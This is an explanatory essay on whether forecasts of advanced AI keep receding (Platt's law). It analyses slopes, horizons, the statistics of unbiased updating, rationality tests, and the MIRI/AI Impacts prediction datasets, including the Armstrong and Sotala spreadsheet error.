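# Do Forecasts of Advanced AI Keep Moving Later? The Evidence and the Effect of Outliers

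## What it means for AI forecasts to recede

People have been forecasting advanced artificial intelligence for about sixty years. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far cleverer than any person, within the twentieth century. No one did. Forecasts recede when the predicted year gets later as time passes. A common criticism of AI forecasts is that the predicted year gets later as fast as time passes, so advanced AI is always a few decades away. People still make this criticism. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects the heads of technology companies of revising their predictions so that the breakthrough stays the same distance from the present. Anyone with a set of dated forecasts can test the criticism, but the people who make it do not all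 mean the same thing.

### Where the claim comes from

The tendency of AI forecasts to recede is usually called Platt's law, after the science-fiction writer Charles Platt. The law says, half-jokingly, that any forecast puts strong AI (AI that equals the human mind) thirty years after the forecast itself. An early written trace is in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added in brackets that Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. He cites the remark as a "Private Communication". Platt's complaint, as Vinge reports it, is looser than the law, because the thirty years are how long enthusiasts had been making such claims rather than how far ahead they placed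 strong AI.

Someone who repeats "within thirty years" every January moves the forecast a year later each time, which doesn't happen with a fixed date such as "by 2030". Vinge saw this problem with his own phrase and, to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

On 1 December 2021, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* to criticize Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, mainly by comparison with the human brain, a human childhood, the genome and the whole of evolution. She then projected algorithms, chip prices and spending forward to find when someone could afford that much computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022)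 summarizes her forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The report mattered because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had asked for it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the foundation, called the report's method the best available "best guess estimate" in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an invented dialogue in which Yudkowsky's character asks whether the report puts AGI (artificial general intelligence) about thirty years away. A character who stands for the foundation admits to a median of 2050, thirty years after 2020, and Yudkowsky's character cites Platt. The argument is roughly that thirty years sounds "reasonable" to would-be forecasters, as it did in the 1980s, and that someone building a model with many uncertain inputs can arrive at a reasonable-sounding figure without meaning to.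 On this argument, a median of exactly thirty years is a sign that the number came from psychology.

The dialogue illustrates how that could happen. Humbali, a character whom Yudkowsky wrote to be wrong, thinks a median later than thirty years would be a confident claim that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and an earlier median would be a confident claim that it probably will. Thirty years therefore feels modest to him. After ten years, a thirty-year median would feel just as modest, but the forecast date would be ten years later.

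The foundation's character fairly replies that a sound method might have pointed to 2050 in whatever year anyone tried it, and its makers might happen to have written it up in 2020. The character adds that the report tries to show that the same method would have given about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky's character answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another such estimate, again putting AGI thirty years away. One forecast can't show which character is right about how the date moves, because a forecast of 2050 made in 2020 fits both "always thirty years away" and "always 2050".

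The essay's argument depends little on Platt's law. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called the appeal to it "kind of a low blow". Yudkowsky's main objection is that the first AGI will use computation so differently from a brain that comparing the two is as useless for predicting when AGI will arrive as comparing their power consumption in watts. This objection needs its own defence, whether or not Platt's law is true.

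### Horizon and slope

Four quantities are used to test the claim that AI forecasts recede. The statement year, t, is the year someone makes a forecast. The forecast year, F, is the year that person expects the milestone. The horizon, F − t, is the number of years between the two. The slope, b, is the number of years the forecast year moves for each year that passes. For Cotra's report, t is 2020, F is 2052 and the horizon is 32 years.

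That value of F is a median, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. The choice of percentile matters because the same report's horizon is 11 years at 10% and about 80 years at 80%. Vinge's "within thirty years" sets an outer limit and gives no median. A collection that mixes medians, other percentiles and outer limits can show a trend that doesn't reflect any forecaster's views.

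The simplest description of a moving date is a straight line:

F = a + bt

Here a fixes the height of the line and b its steepness. Platt's law is the line with a = 30 and b = 1. Suppose that forecasters in 2000 expected AI in 2040. Their date could then go five ways:

| Slope b | Forecast year in 2020 | Horizon in 2000 | Horizon in 2020 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2035 | 40 | 15 | The date moves earlier |
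| 0 | 2040 | 40 | 20 | The date stays fixed |
| 0.5 | 2050 | 40 | 30 | The date moves later but still gets nearer |
| 1 | 2060 | 40 | 40 | The horizon stays constant |
| 1.5 | 2070 | 40 | 50 | The horizon grows |

Casual talk about receding forecasts tends to miss the middle case, b = 0.5. The date then slips by six months a year, so the forecasts do recede, but forecasters in 2020 are ten years closer to their date than forecasters were in 2000. The horizon shrinks by 1 − b years for every year that passes. If the line held, a horizon of H years would reach zero after H/(1 − b) years. A 40-year horizon in 2000 would reach zero in 2040 for b = 0, in 2080 for b = 0.5, and never for a slope of 1 or more. The claim that AI is always a few decades off is true only near b = 1, so evidence that b is above 0 is far from enough to establish it.

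Some authors plot the forecast year against the statement year, and others plot the horizon. The two graphs hold the same information, but they are easy to misread side by side. Subtract t from both sides of the line:

F − t = a + (b − 1)t

The horizon therefore has a slope of b − 1. This holds exactly for a line fitted by least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical errors. Subtracting t from every forecast and from the line leaves each error unchanged, so the best line for the forecasts, minus t, is the best line for the horizons.

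A flat line through forecast years means that the predicted date has stayed the same, while a flat line through horizons means that AI has remained equally far off, as Platt's law predicts. Scattered data can be consistent with both. Suppose that a fit gives b = 0.5 with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the slope) of 0.4. The estimate is then 1.25 standard errors from both 0 and 1, which by the usual conventions is not a significant difference from either. These data would not justify concluding that the date has held steady or that AI is always equally far off. But an author who found no significant trend in forecast years could draw the first conclusion, and one who found no significant trend in horizons could draw the second.

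### Movement, distance and bias

Discussions of Platt's law conflate the claims that the forecast date moves later by about one year per year, that the typical horizon is about thirty years, and that the forecasts are biased. Any of these can be true without the others.

Forecasts can recede without being thirty years away. In two well-known examples from Astral Codex Ten, the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1988, forecast advanced AI for 2010, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2001, forecast it for 2023. Both horizons were 22 years, but the date moved thirteen years later in the thirteen years between the forecasts, a slope of exactly 1. Forecasts can also have a typical horizon of thirty years without the date moving. If there were one forecast from each year between 1980 and 2020, all for 2030, the horizons would run from 50 years down to 10, with a median of 30.

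Alexander considered separately whether forecasts had moved later and how far ahead they looked, after Matthew Barnett's fits gave different results with and without the latest dates. He thought the claim that forecasts had moved later was "truish" when comparing 1960 with the present, but not obviously true after 1980. He then compared a typical horizon of 25 years, from one of Barnett's fits, with Cotra's 32 years, and could not decide whether the gap was big enough to show that she wasn't following Platt's law. He also doubted, with some reason, that this was the right way to think about the question, because forecasts must have some typical horizon, and a new forecast falling near it is weak evidence of anything.

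Forecasters are biased if their errors are predictably too early or too late, and neither the slope nor the horizon measures that directly. A careful forecaster's date can move later because each year without advanced AI rules out the earliest dates. If the date doesn't move, that may only be because the forecaster has stopped looking at the evidence.

The direction of the supposed bias is also uncertain. Sceptics cite receding dates to argue that forecasters expect AI too soon, as Moravec seems to have done. Yudkowsky, however, thought the report's date was too late, and admitted that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Alexander noticed the awkwardness of using the failures of forecasters who had predicted AI too early against a forecast that Yudkowsky believed was too late. Later events have supported Yudkowsky more on the direction than on the law. According to *What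 Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the report, a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and most discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those dates are all less than thirty years away, so thirty years is evidently no longer the figure that sounds reasonable.

### The Maes–Garreau law

The Maes-Garreau law, another rule about suspiciously convenient dates, is easy to confuse with Platt's. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before the "Maes-Garreau point", the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who makes it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when humans would be able to download their minds into computers, and plotted the dates against the years in which the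 predictors would turn seventy. The years matched for each of them. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed a similar hope about other technologies, and Kevin Kelly named the law after the two in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*.

The evidence for the Maes-Garreau law is thin. Maes did not keep her data. Kelly collected predictions himself and found that half of the forecasters expected the Singularity, when superhuman AI takes over technological progress, before their deaths, but only by assuming that they would live to 100. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI would arrive, using a collection of public predictions. If people placed AI near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative. AI Impacts concludes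 that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. This result counts most against the version in which predicted dates cluster just before death, whereas Kelly claimed only that they fall sometime before it.

The two laws also imply different slopes. A person who ties the date to her seventieth birthday gives the same year whenever she is asked, so her own slope is 0. But if forecasters in every decade are about forty and all reason this way, each new group expects AI about thirty years ahead, and the forecasts pooled across decades follow Platt's law, with a slope of 1. Forecasts from different people can therefore have a slope of 1 even when no individual's forecast moves.

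### Different milestones

All of this treats F as the year of a single event, but forecasters have not agreed on which event. Human-level AI is, loosely, AI that matches people across the range of tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* sets a higher bar, defining it as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Transformative AI, the subject of Cotra's report, is AI that brings about a change as great as the industrial revolution. In her definition, it would have to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20% or 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. A forecaster could reasonably expect AGI some years before growth on that scale. Vinge was forecasting a different event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

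Forecasts can appear to recede when only the milestone has changed. Suppose a forecaster always expects AGI in 2035 and transformative AI in 2045. If someone records her AGI date in 2020 and her transformative AI date in 2030, her forecast for "AI" will seem to have moved ten years later over that decade.

Something close to this has happened with Moravec. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as his date for strong AI. In the comments the researcher Paul Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec dates only the computing power for a humanlike machine: a supercomputer costing $10 million would have it before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would have it by 2030. Another commenter pointed to the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's book, which would make his date for human-level machines 2028. The other dates in this much-cited group are no easier to line up:

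| Forecaster | Statement year | Forecast year | Horizon | What the year refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 | Strong AI, or only the hardware for it |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 | Outer limit for greater-than-human intelligence |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 | A $1,000 computer with a brain's computing power |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 | Median for transformative AI |

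A least-squares line through these four forecasts has a slope of 1.23, so the horizon grows by almost a quarter of a year every year. If Moravec's forecast is taken as 2028 instead of 2010, the slope is 0.85 and the horizon shrinks. Whether the horizon grows or shrinks here depends entirely on how one reads Moravec's 1988 book, and four hand-picked forecasts are far too few to establish either trend.

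## How an unbiased forecaster's date would move

Suppose a forecaster has estimated the probability that AI will arrive in each future year as well as anyone could. After that, she learns only whether AI has arrived, once each New Year. Until it does, her forecast year can't move earlier and will usually move later. Depending on her initial probabilities, it may move by half a year, one year (as in Platt's law), or two years for each year that passes.

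### Learning only that AI has not arrived

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that AI has not arrived by year t. It starts at 1 and falls over time. A forecaster who reaches year t without AI must rule out every outcome in which AI arrived by then and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The probability that AI will not arrive by a later year u is then S(u)/S(t). This is the standard conditioning rule in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) states it compactly.

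Her median, m, is the year for which that probability is one half:

S(m) = S(t)/2

As t increases, S(t) falls, so S(m) must fall too, which means that m gets later. Its speed depends on the hazard rate, h, the chance of arrival per year given that AI has not arrived yet. Differentiating both sides of the equation, with h = −S′/S, gives

slope = h(t)/h(m)

The slope is the hazard rate now divided by the hazard rate at the median date. A forecaster's slope is 1 if she thinks the two rates are equal, below 1 if she thinks AI is less likely to arrive in a given year now than later, and above 1 if she thinks it is more likely. The slope is 0 only if she gave AI no chance of arriving now.

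### Slopes of 1, 1/2 and 2

A constant hazard rate λ gives S(t) = e^(−λt), so the median is always ln 2/λ years away. For a horizon of thirty years, λ must be ln 2/30, or about 2.3% a year. A forecaster who believes in this rate says 2020 when asked in 1990 and 2050 when asked in 2020, and she keeps saying "thirty years" until AI arrives. Her forecasts follow Platt's law exactly, but she makes no mistake if the rate really is 2.3%, because AI then has an even chance of arriving within thirty years of each forecast. If she had started in 1960, she would have had a one-in-four chance of reaching 2020 without AI.

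Another forecaster may be sure that AI will arrive by some last year L, but have no idea when before then. With a uniform distribution, her median is always halfway between the present and L:

m = (t + L)/2

If L is 2100, in 2000 she forecasts that AI will arrive in 2050, and in 2020 she forecasts 2060. Her date moves half a year later each year, even though she thinks AI is increasingly likely to arrive within the next twelve months. She puts that chance at 1% in 2000, 1.25% in 2020 and 10% in 2090.

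Most people would also give "never" some probability. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a tourist who starts waiting for a bus at 11:30 p.m. Buses come every half hour, so if hers is still running, it is equally likely to come in any five-minute interval before midnight. But only 60% of the city's routes run that late. If no bus has come by 11:55, the chance that one will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 20%, while the chance that one will come before midnight has fallen from 60% to 20%. Her median arrival time starts at 11:55 and moves later by half a minute for every minute she waits, until at 11:40 it reaches midnight. After that, she thinks it more likely than not that no bus is coming, so her median becomes "never". The same can happen to an AI forecaster who gives "never" a substantial probability.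 Her date moves later for years and then jumps to "never", though nothing has happened except that time has passed.

The slope of 2 comes from a rule of thumb that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. The rule is that something that has lasted a certain time has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. More generally, the chance that it will last at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). The search for AI is usually counted from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the median for its success is

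m = t + (t − 1956)

Someone who used the rule in 1986, after thirty years, would have forecast 2016, and someone who used it in 2016, after sixty years, would have forecast 2076.

| Belief about AI's arrival | Median in 1986 | Median in 2016 | Slope | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of 2.3% a year | 2016 | 2046 | 1 | Constant |
| Uniform up to 2100 | 2043 | 2058 | 1/2 | Rises |
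| As long again as since 1956 | 2016 | 2076 | 2 | Falls |

The same calculation works on real forecasts, which rarely have such neat shapes. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. Suppose it hasn't arrived by then and nothing else has changed. S(t) is then 0.9, and her new median is the year by which she originally gave it a 55% chance. A straight line between her figures for 2052 and 2100 puts that year at about 2060. Her median would have moved eight years later in eleven years, a slope of roughly 0.7, without any change in her views about how AI develops.

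### When a growing horizon is reasonable

An unbiased forecaster's horizon can get a year longer every year if she doesn't know the hazard rate. Each year without AI is some evidence that the rate is low, so she expects a longer wait than she did the year before.

Tom Davidson did this calculation in a 2021 report on AGI for Open Philanthropy. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that the yearly chance of success is fixed and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After N years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). With 64 years of failure since 1956, that chance is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. The chance of k further years without AGI is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + k), which is one half when k = N + 1. The median remaining wait is therefore one year longer than the time already spent, or 65 years after 64 years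 of trying.

Davidson rejected this calculation because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. When he lowered that first-year chance to 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to 4%. The median wait becomes 363 years, but the median date still moves two years later for each year of failure, because one year passes and another is added to the wait. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or computation instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so he expected many more attempts in the near future, and his central estimates for 2036 rose to 8% and 15%. Within his framework, past failure alone can't justify a chance much below 5% by 2036 unless the forecaster already expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

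Whether "as long again" suits AI depends on what else the forecaster knows. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that Gott's rule follows from only one prior distribution, in which the probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². That distribution has no time scale, so the rule is reasonable only for someone who can't identify one. Dogs have a known lifespan, so Caves offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favour, that each of six dogs over ten years old would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six.

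For AI, the price of computation and estimates of how much a brain uses give at least a rough time scale, so a forecaster who trusts them has no reason to let her horizon grow as the field ages. The "as long again" rule also depends on the starting point. Counted from 1956, it suggests a long wait. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) applies it instead to the rapid progress in AI since 2019, and gets a median of seven more years of such progress, with a 22% chance of less than two.

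### Why the revisions can still average zero

Each of the forecasters above can predict that she will probably move her date later, which seems to break a basic rule of probability. A rational forecaster's revisions must average zero, because if she could predict that she would raise her number, she should raise it now.

The two facts are compatible because "probably" and "on average" are different things. Suppose AI has a 1/30 chance of arriving each year. The expected wait is 30 years, so in 2000 the expected date is 2030. If a year passes without AI, the expected date becomes 2031, one year later. If AI arrives in that year, the date becomes 2001, which is 29 years earlier. The average revision is

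(29/30)(1) − (1/30)(29) = 0

One large revision in one direction can balance a long run of small revisions in the other. This forecaster has a 71% chance of moving her date later every year for ten years, and a 36% chance of doing so for thirty years.

Every record of AI forecasts so far covers only years in which advanced AI had not arrived. The records therefore include small revisions toward later dates, but not the large revision toward an earlier date that AI's arrival would cause and that would balance them. An average revision toward later dates in these records doesn't show that the forecasters were irrational.

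Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, makes the same argument about forecasting websites, where probabilities often drift steadily in one direction. This is typical of questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, since each day without the event leaves less time for it. Lewis was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had written that a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk. Forecasts can also drift without a deadline. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to be favourable more often than not. Her estimate might rise to 63% two times in three and fall to 54% one time in three, which averages 60%.

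The zero-average rule holds for probabilities and expected dates, but not for medians. With a 1/30 chance each year, the median wait is 21 years, so the median date in 2000 is 2021. A year without AI moves that date one year later, and AI's arrival moves it 20 years earlier. The average revision is (29/30)(1) − (1/30)(20), or 0.3 years. A rational forecaster's median therefore moves later by an average of almost four months a year, even counting the histories in which AI arrives.

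This matters because most AI forecasts are probably medians, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) points out. The same post explains that forecasters can't just switch to expected dates, because if "never" has any probability, the expected date is infinite or undefined. Under Gott's rule it is infinite even for someone who is certain that AI will arrive eventually, because very long waits carry too much weight in the average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the distribution needed for the expected remaining time to be proportional to the present age. Its probabilities must fall faster than 1/T². If the expected remaining time equals the present age, they fall as 1/T³, and the slope of the median is about 1.4. This is quite different from the slope when there is an even chance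 of waiting as long again.

### Tests that can detect bias

A rational forecaster's slope can be 1/2, 1 or 2, so a positive slope does not show bias. Economists have better tests for bias, but those tests require more than a list of dates.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) proposed testing successive forecasts of a fixed event, such as a country's growth in a particular year, by checking whether one revision predicts the next. A forecaster who reacts too timidly to news will move part of the way now and the rest later, so upward revisions will tend to follow upward revisions. Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 cases. Sluggish revision was evidently common among professional forecasters, so it is reasonable to suspect it in people who forecast AI as well.

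The test needs several forecasts of the same event from the same source, and preferably many such series. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, used about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered pooling forecasts of different events to give the test more power when each event has only a few.

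The test also requires events whose outcomes are known. A forecaster who gives AI a 1/30 chance of arriving each year moves her date one year later every year until it arrives. Anyone could predict her next revision, and would be wrong only in the year AI arrived. Economic forecasts avoid this problem because the year ends and the statistics are published. For AI, one would need the same people's forecasts of many technologies, including some that have since arrived. Alternatively, one could calculate how far each forecaster's date should have moved through waiting alone, and test the remaining movement. But that requires her whole probability distribution at the time of each forecast, and few people publish one.

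The second test comes from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021). It applies to the probability p of a yes-or-no event, such as the arrival of AI by 2050. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster has moved too much if she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, and too little if she becomes certain with hardly any movement.

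Like Nordhaus's test, this one gives the wrong answer when the record is unfinished or one-sided. If we repeatedly ask the forecaster who believes in a constant 2.3% chance a year whether AI will arrive within a fixed thirty-year window, she starts at 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.25. If AI doesn't arrive, her probability falls to zero in thirty small steps, with a total movement of only about 0.009. If AI does arrive, her probability jumps to 100%, and the movement averages about 0.49. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.25, which matches her initial uncertainty, as it should. A critic who saw only the histories in which AI didn't arrive would conclude that she had hardly reacted to anything.

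Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single series of tiny movements can never be enough to reject rationality, but a single series with very large movements can be. If the series starts at 50% and ends in certainty, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of producing a total above 5. They also show that a series of expected values can't be tested without some information about the forecaster's uncertainty, so a list of expected dates is not enough. They add that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one outcome, the pattern critics of AI forecasts complain about.

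When they applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. The forecasters in Nordhaus's tests, by contrast, revised too slowly, so results from other fields don't settle which way AI forecasters are likely to err.

A scatter of one-off statements by different people can't supply the data for either test. Each person appears only once, so the scatter contains no revisions, and its slope may reflect only differences between those people. Most such statements also lack probabilities. Averaging the statements doesn't help, because the average can fail a test that every individual would pass. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes this problem in a simpler test, which compares forecasts with outcomes. A consensus can look inefficient in that test even when each forecaster uses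 her partial information well.

The number of forecast dates that have already passed is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If a hundred people in 1970 had each given AI an even chance of arriving by 2000, all hundred dates would have passed without it. But they were all forecasting the same event, so even if their estimate was right, there was a 50% chance that every date would pass without AI.

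### Evidence of fast progress

Real forecasters also learn how the research is going, and good news can move their dates earlier. Suppose the forecaster with a thirty-year horizon sees results during the year that persuade her to double her hazard rate. Her horizon falls to fifteen years, so even though a year has passed, her date moves fourteen years earlier. She needs a much smaller increase to keep her date the same, from 2.31% to 2.39% in the first year, though over twenty years she would have to triple her rate. If her date stays fixed for two decades while AI fails to arrive, that is a sign that she has become considerably more optimistic about the pace of research.

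New information can move a forecast date far more than the passage of time does. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022.

Striking results are easier to notice than their absence. In the interview *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, Lawsen points out that someone who expects very fast progress should treat a week in which nothing happens as substantial evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to a fast world, where each month has a 50% chance of a striking result, and a slow world, where the chance is 10%. A month without one should lower her probability of the fast world from 50% to about 36%. If she revises her date after every breakthrough but ignores the quiet months, the date will end up too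 early.

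## Collected public predictions and the fits made to them

People who want to check Platt's law usually use a collection of public predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization then called the Singularity Institute. The predictions are one-off remarks, so they can't be used for the tests of bias that Nordhaus or Augenblick and Rabin devised, but they show roughly how far away people have thought AI was and, less clearly, whether the predicted date has moved.

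Wang and Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Many had no date, since the collection also included arguments that AI is impossible. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) selected the 95 that included a date for when a machine would match human cognitive abilities, and looked for patterns in them.

### Turning remarks into dates

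Few of the 95 predictions gave a year with a 50% chance attached, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called its median. He used the midpoint of a range and the median response to a survey. He made no adjustment when forecasters had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, because the collection held about as many of one as of the other. He also had to decide, case by case, whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline. That choice makes a big difference for Platt's law. Vinge's "within thirty years", for example, has a horizon of fifteen years if it is a range and thirty if it is a deadline.

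In 2015, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published an edited version, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The editors removed survey summaries, because a survey's median and one person's public statement are different kinds of evidence. They also removed duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, some entries from biased sampling, and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. They added a few predictions that the original search had missed, bringing the total to 65.

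The ten-year rule stops frequent forecasters from dominating the collection, but it also hides changes of mind. I. J. Good guessed 1978 in 1962 and "c. 1994" in 1970, according to Muehlhauser (2016). Because those statements are only eight years apart, the rule would allow only one of them, and the data would omit his sixteen-year revision.

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's median with two dates. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year by which, on the forecaster's statement, AI probably won't have arrived. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which, on that statement, it probably will have. Many statements give only one of the two:

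| Statement | maxIY | minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | 2080 | None |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | None | 3000 |

Both dates record what a person said, which can differ greatly from what the person believes. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive by 2020 and answers "yes" when an interviewer asks about 2060 gets a minPY of 2060. The forecaster in the last row may well expect AI this century. A minPY is therefore an upper bound on the year by which the forecaster would give AI a 50% chance of arriving, though anyone who fits a line to these dates treats them as best guesses.

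Armstrong's method has the opposite fault. Someone who says "in about 100 years" probably means much the same thing as someone who says "within about 100 years", but a coder who takes the midpoint of the range will place the two predictions fifty years apart.

In the edited data, the median is 2030 for Armstrong's dates, 2033 for maxIY and 2037 for minPY. The averages are much further apart, at 2046 for Armstrong's dates and 2067 for both maxIY and minPY. AI Impacts calls its own averages "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates influence them so much. The most extreme is a forecast of the year 3012, which AI Impacts left off the plot in *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015). The forecaster made it in 2012, exactly a thousand years earlier, so it may be more of a round number than an estimate. Among about sixty dates, that one forecast raises the average by about sixteen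 years.

### A favourite horizon and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test a folk theory that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. Forecasters supposedly favour such dates because they can claim to be working on something important, and will have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) had horizons of 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was weak evidence for the theory, which seems right, since almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The result also fits poorly with the exact form of Platt's law, because the most popular horizons were shorter than thirty years.

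They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die, only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of that date. This counts against the version of the law in which dates cluster around death. Sotala also made a count relevant to Kevin Kelly's looser version, in which people merely expect to live long enough to see the technology. Assuming a lifespan of eighty years, he found that 31 predictions placed AI within the forecaster's expected lifetime and 34 did not. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27. If the hope that AI would save them from death were driving people's predictions, far more than half of the dates should have fallen within the forecaster's lifetime.

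Armstrong and Sotala drew their most pessimistic conclusion from 15 predictions that had already failed. These had much the same distribution of horizons as the whole collection, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this comparison is misleading. If three people in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively, then by the end of 2010 all three ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year predictions and one of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions therefore have shorter horizons than average even when forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the failed predictions have the same distribution of horizons as the whole collection, forecasters' habits probably did change.

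The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the paper's public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each forecaster had reached a date, and both agreed. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. It appeared 62 times, matching the number of "experts" in the paper, and the other 33 entries were counted as "non-experts".

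Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Good each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert. Grace estimated that only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously doubtful as judgements of expertise, but thought this was too many to learn much about experts from the original finding.

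Armstrong then reanalysed AI Impacts' version of the data, with the forecasters sorted by field:

| Group | Horizon of 10–25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different from one another. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, and people outside all three fields expect it latest, though AI Impacts found only nine predictions from this last group. The error doesn't affect the overall preference for horizons of about two decades, because that count didn't depend on who was an expert. But the 36% in this table is less striking than the 36% in the original paper, because it covers a range of horizons about 50% wider.

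The right-hand column matters more for Platt's law. Over a fifth of the predictions had horizons of more than 75 years, so the prediction of the year 3012 is not the only late forecast in this collection.

### People who never publish a date

People who expect AI in 2300, or never, have little reason to write about when it will arrive. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several ways this could skew a collection like MIRI's. People who expect AI within a decade are more worried about it and so write about it more, and publishers prefer alarming books. People also like to state opinions they think others don't share, which should make very early and very late dates overrepresented compared with those in between. Experts are also a biased sample, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias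 from optimistic experts*, this should affect AGI researchers most, because they have chosen the most ambitious part of the field.

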